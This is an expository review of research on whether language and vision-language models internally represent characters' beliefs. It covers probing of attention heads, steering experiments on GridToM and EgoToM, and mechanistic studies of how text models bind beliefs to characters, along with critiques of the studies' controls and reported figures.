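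*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports an early experiment on Mistral-7B, a text-only model. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model reads the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For each attention head, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80%.

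Truth alone can't explain the 80%, although a probe for belief might be tracking it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites evidence that models represent truth along a roughly straight direction, but Noor is right in half the stories, so a head that registered only truth would match her beliefs half the time. A head that registered only whether she saw the swap would do no better, because each story comes with both statements. The output of the successful heads must combine truth with whether she saw the swap. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that belief representations become more reliable in larger models and with training to follow instructions.

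### An agent's view and the full view

Li and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who made *EgoToM*) applied the method to video with GridToM, the grid-world test on which GPT-4o completed only 6.2% of the pairs. The test has 1,296 videos with matching text. In a typical video, a yellow agent watches a white agent enter the red room, then goes into the green room. The white agent then moves to the purple room. If the yellow agent left its door open, it sees the move and has a true belief about where the white agent is. If it closed the door, it falsely believes the white agent is still in the red room.

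| Complete pairs correct (guessing gets 25%) | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Doubao 1.5 (separate model for text) | 16.8% | 7.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small (DeepSeek-V3 for text) | 13.4% | 2.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.6% | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The text specifies whether the yellow agent can see what happens outside, so GPT-4o's score of 14.2% is hard to blame on perception. With video, perception did cause some of the errors. GPT-4o correctly answered 76% of control questions about the agents' colours and which rooms they entered, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered 37%.

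Li and colleagues then trained probes on LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. For the true-belief stories, they trained the probes to separate correct from incorrect statements about the yellow agent's belief. For the false-belief stories, the two classes were the full video and the video as the yellow agent would see it, with everything beyond the closed door masked. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers onwards separated the classes. The researchers conclude that the models distinguish an agent's view from the full view.

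The false-belief half of this evidence is weak because the two classes look different on the screen. A head that responded to a large masked area could separate the classes without representing anyone's view. In the test itself, the model gets only the full video and must work out what the agent can't see. A fairer probe would use the same video and vary only whether the statement described the agent's belief or the facts, as Zhu and colleagues did with Noor.

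### Changing the activity

If the answer depends on a head's activity along some direction, changing that activity should change the answer. Researchers take the heads with the most accurate probes and replace the output of each, an intervention often called steering:

new output = x + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activity along the direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Li and colleagues pushed the activity towards the yellow agent's perspective. The second-order questions in the table ask what the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes.

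| Video and text, before → after the push | True belief | False belief | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, first-order | 53.2% → 63.8% | 42.8% → 51.6% | 0.8% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, first-order | 26.6% → 60.4% | 97.0% → 97.4% | 23.6% → 31.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, second-order | 48.7% → 61.1% | 39.8% → 42.2% | 0.2% → 10.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, second-order | 64.3% → 75.1% | 37.8% → 46.6% | 15.4% → 24.2% |

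LLaVA-NeXT-Video had the largest gain in complete pairs, but it rose from near zero to 22%, which is still below the 25% expected from random guessing. It started near zero because it nearly always gave the same answer to both versions of a story, so any disturbance that made its answers vary more would raise the score towards 25%. A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much of the gain came from disturbance alone, but the published table of gains doesn't include one.

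Qwen2-VL's first-order figures can't all come from the same run. A model that answers 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other correctly must get both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. Perhaps the researchers chose the best strength separately for each column.

When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's internal activity in random directions, its score on false beliefs stayed at 33%. Pushing towards "Noor believes it, but it isn't true" raised the score to 66%, and complete pairs rose from 31% to 58%. This direction also helped somewhat on two other kinds of question, including predicting what a character would do. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, however, the same method mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, and complete pairs barely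 changed (37% to 38%).

### Steering with video alone

*Video-Only ToM* introduces a related method called VisionToM and tests it on *EgoToM*'s questions about what a camera wearer wants, believes and will do next. The models receive the video, the question and the answer options, but no description of events.

VisionToM adds two corrections to selected heads. For the first, the researchers alter the video frames slightly so that the model answers wrongly, then measure how its activity differs from that on the clean frames. For the second, they keep the video fixed and compare the model's activity when it reads a right answer with its activity when it reads a wrong one. Small networks learn to move the wrong-answer activity towards the right-answer activity. The researchers used 30% of the questions for this and tested on the rest.

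| Goals / beliefs / actions, % correct | Unchanged | Random direction | Reversed corrections | VisionToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 61.5 / 38.9 / 24.0 | 62.1 / 39.2 / 25.4 | 50.6 / 20.6 / 10.1 | 74.5 / 45.3 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 / 35.6 / 31.1 | 87.1 / 36.0 / 31.9 | 60.3 / 24.3 / 14.3 | 88.9 / 42.0 / 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0 / 43.6 / 37.1 | 86.2 / 43.6 / 39.1 | 79.7 / 35.5 / 25.8 | 91.5 / 59.8 / 57.3 |

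Random directions changed the scores by at most 2 points, and reversing the corrections lowered every score, so simply disturbing the models' activity doesn't explain these gains. There were only about 240 test questions of each kind, so LLaVA-NeXT-Video's gain on beliefs amounts to about 15 questions, but the largest model's gains of 16 and 20 points are too large to attribute to chance.

It is less clear what the corrections contain. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers in *EgoToM*, so a correction learned from right and wrong answers might partly capture how right answers tend to sound. A text-only model beat radiologists by using this kind of pattern. A simple check would be to apply the corrections without showing the model the video.

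Corrections learned on *EgoToM* raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the belief questions in *MMToM-QA* from 47% to 64%, although *MMToM-QA* uses simulated apartments and differently worded questions. This is somewhat reassuring, because the corrections must contain something more general than the style of one test's answers.

The results for free-form answers suggest that part of the effect is that the model answers more often instead of saying it can't tell. The share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about goals that were both correct and informative rose from 9% to 35%. The share that were informative rose from 14% to 46%, but the share that were correct barely changed (76% to 78%). In one example, the unaided model replied that the video gave no information about the person's future goals. Giving fewer such replies makes the model more useful, but it may not be any better at inferring goals.

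### Information that goes unused

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information, but the model may not use it. LLaVA-Video, for example, encoded which way an object moved but usually gave the wrong direction. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes a similar finding, known as "seeing but not believing", in which models pick up a relevant visual cue but don't make full use of it in their answers.

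Majumdar and colleagues used their scenes with levers and gates to look for unused information about beliefs in the models' internal activity. Their probes were 78–94% accurate at classifying statements about what an agent had seen. To check that this wasn't luck, they trained the same probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. This control is necessary because researchers test so many attention heads. If 1,024 probes guessed at random on 100 items each, the best would typically get about 66% right.

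But shuffling breaks every link between the activity and the labels, so it can't show which link a successful probe relied on. In this test, the agent did not see the event in about two thirds of the scenes, so a probe that responded only to the word "not" in the statement would score about 66%. The best probe on Qwen2-VL was already 100% accurate a quarter of the way through the scene, when the traveller had probably not crossed yet, so it can hardly have relied on whether the helper saw the crossing.

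*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses a better safeguard by comparing the probe with a prediction from the prompt's text alone. Its probes predicted almost perfectly whether a model was about to ask a clarifying question, scoring about 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on one model, predictions from the prompt's words and a few facts about the task scored 0.93–0.99. The paper concludes that the important result is the one that still holds when researchers intervene.

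When Majumdar and colleagues pushed activity along the belief direction, or removed the activity along that direction, the advice about letting go hardly changed. The same method changed answers about the number, colour and shape of objects in an unrelated test, so it wasn't too weak to have any effect.

Two details complicate the conclusion that the models represent the belief but don't use it for action. For the first helper, pushing a model towards "true" never made it more accurate about what she saw than pushing it away from "true" did, so the direction may partly control how readily the model says yes. And pushing InternVL2.5 along a different direction, linked to whether the helper could tell what had happened, changed its advice in 15% of scenes, so its advice was evidently not completely fixed.

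### How text models tie a belief to a character

Research on text has gone further. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which Llama-3-70B answers questions about short stories. For example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains.

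According to their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container together with the mark for the drink. When the question brings up the marks for Carla and her container again, the model uses them to look back to where the matching marks are stored and retrieves "second drink". Another lookback then retrieves the word "coffee".

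To test this, the researchers copied activity from a different story, in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. If the copied activity contained the word itself, the answer to the original story should become "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the answer should become "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying from beyond layer 56 produced "tea". A model that had merely memorised typical answers would probably not behave this way.

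When the text says that one character can see the other, the model forms another marker for that sentence and uses it to retrieve information about the observed character. Copying this activity into a story where the first character couldn't see the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model follows a systematic procedure when it answers questions about beliefs. However, the main experiments used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, and the text stated who could see whom. Most of the procedure could work equally well for tracking who put what where. The finding is also not evidence of computation matching, because nobody has shown that people follow the same procedure.

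Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a belief apart from the truth, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three families of open models, they found a small component of the activity at the colour word that controls the answer about Anna's belief. Changing this component also affected answers about reality, with 87–95% of its usual effect, so it holds a colour but not whether that colour is the one Anna believes or the real one.

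The separation happens at the end of the question, where another component selects either the believed colour or the real one. The researchers copied this component from a text describing someone's belief about a different object. The model then answered "blue" to a question it normally answers with "red", and never gave the colour from the other text.

In one model, a probe at the colour word nevertheless identified with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. A researcher who relied on that probe would have looked in the wrong place for the separation between belief and reality.

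Steering may make a model reach an answer in a way it doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the selecting component from ordinary runs without adding anything. OLMo-2's accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. The model must therefore have been using that component without steering. A component found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it wasn't specific to one verb.

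Such neat components don't guarantee reliable behaviour. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that the word "thinks" made models more likely to give false-belief answers even when the character had seen everything. They also asked OLMo-2 13B about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. The model's answers still depended on what the other character knew, so it failed to keep track of who believed what.

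### A comparable test with pictures

No vision study has run a test this precise yet. A good test would use a scene with two helpers and a matched scene in which the first helper has a clear view of the gate. Researchers would take the activity thought to represent her view in the matched scene, copy it into the model as it processes the original scene, and then ask what each helper will do and whether the traveller has crossed. If the activity does represent her view, only the prediction for her should change. If it represents truth in general, the answer about the traveller might change too. If it makes the model say yes more often, the prediction for the other helper would probably also change.

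Researchers could remove the same activity from ordinary runs to test whether the model normally uses it. They could also repeat the experiment with filmed scenes to see whether the result holds outside a grid. Majumdar and colleagues' matched scenes provide most of what the experiment needs. But their four models told both helpers to hold on regardless of what each helper had seen, so researchers would first have to find an open model whose advice depends on what a helper can see.
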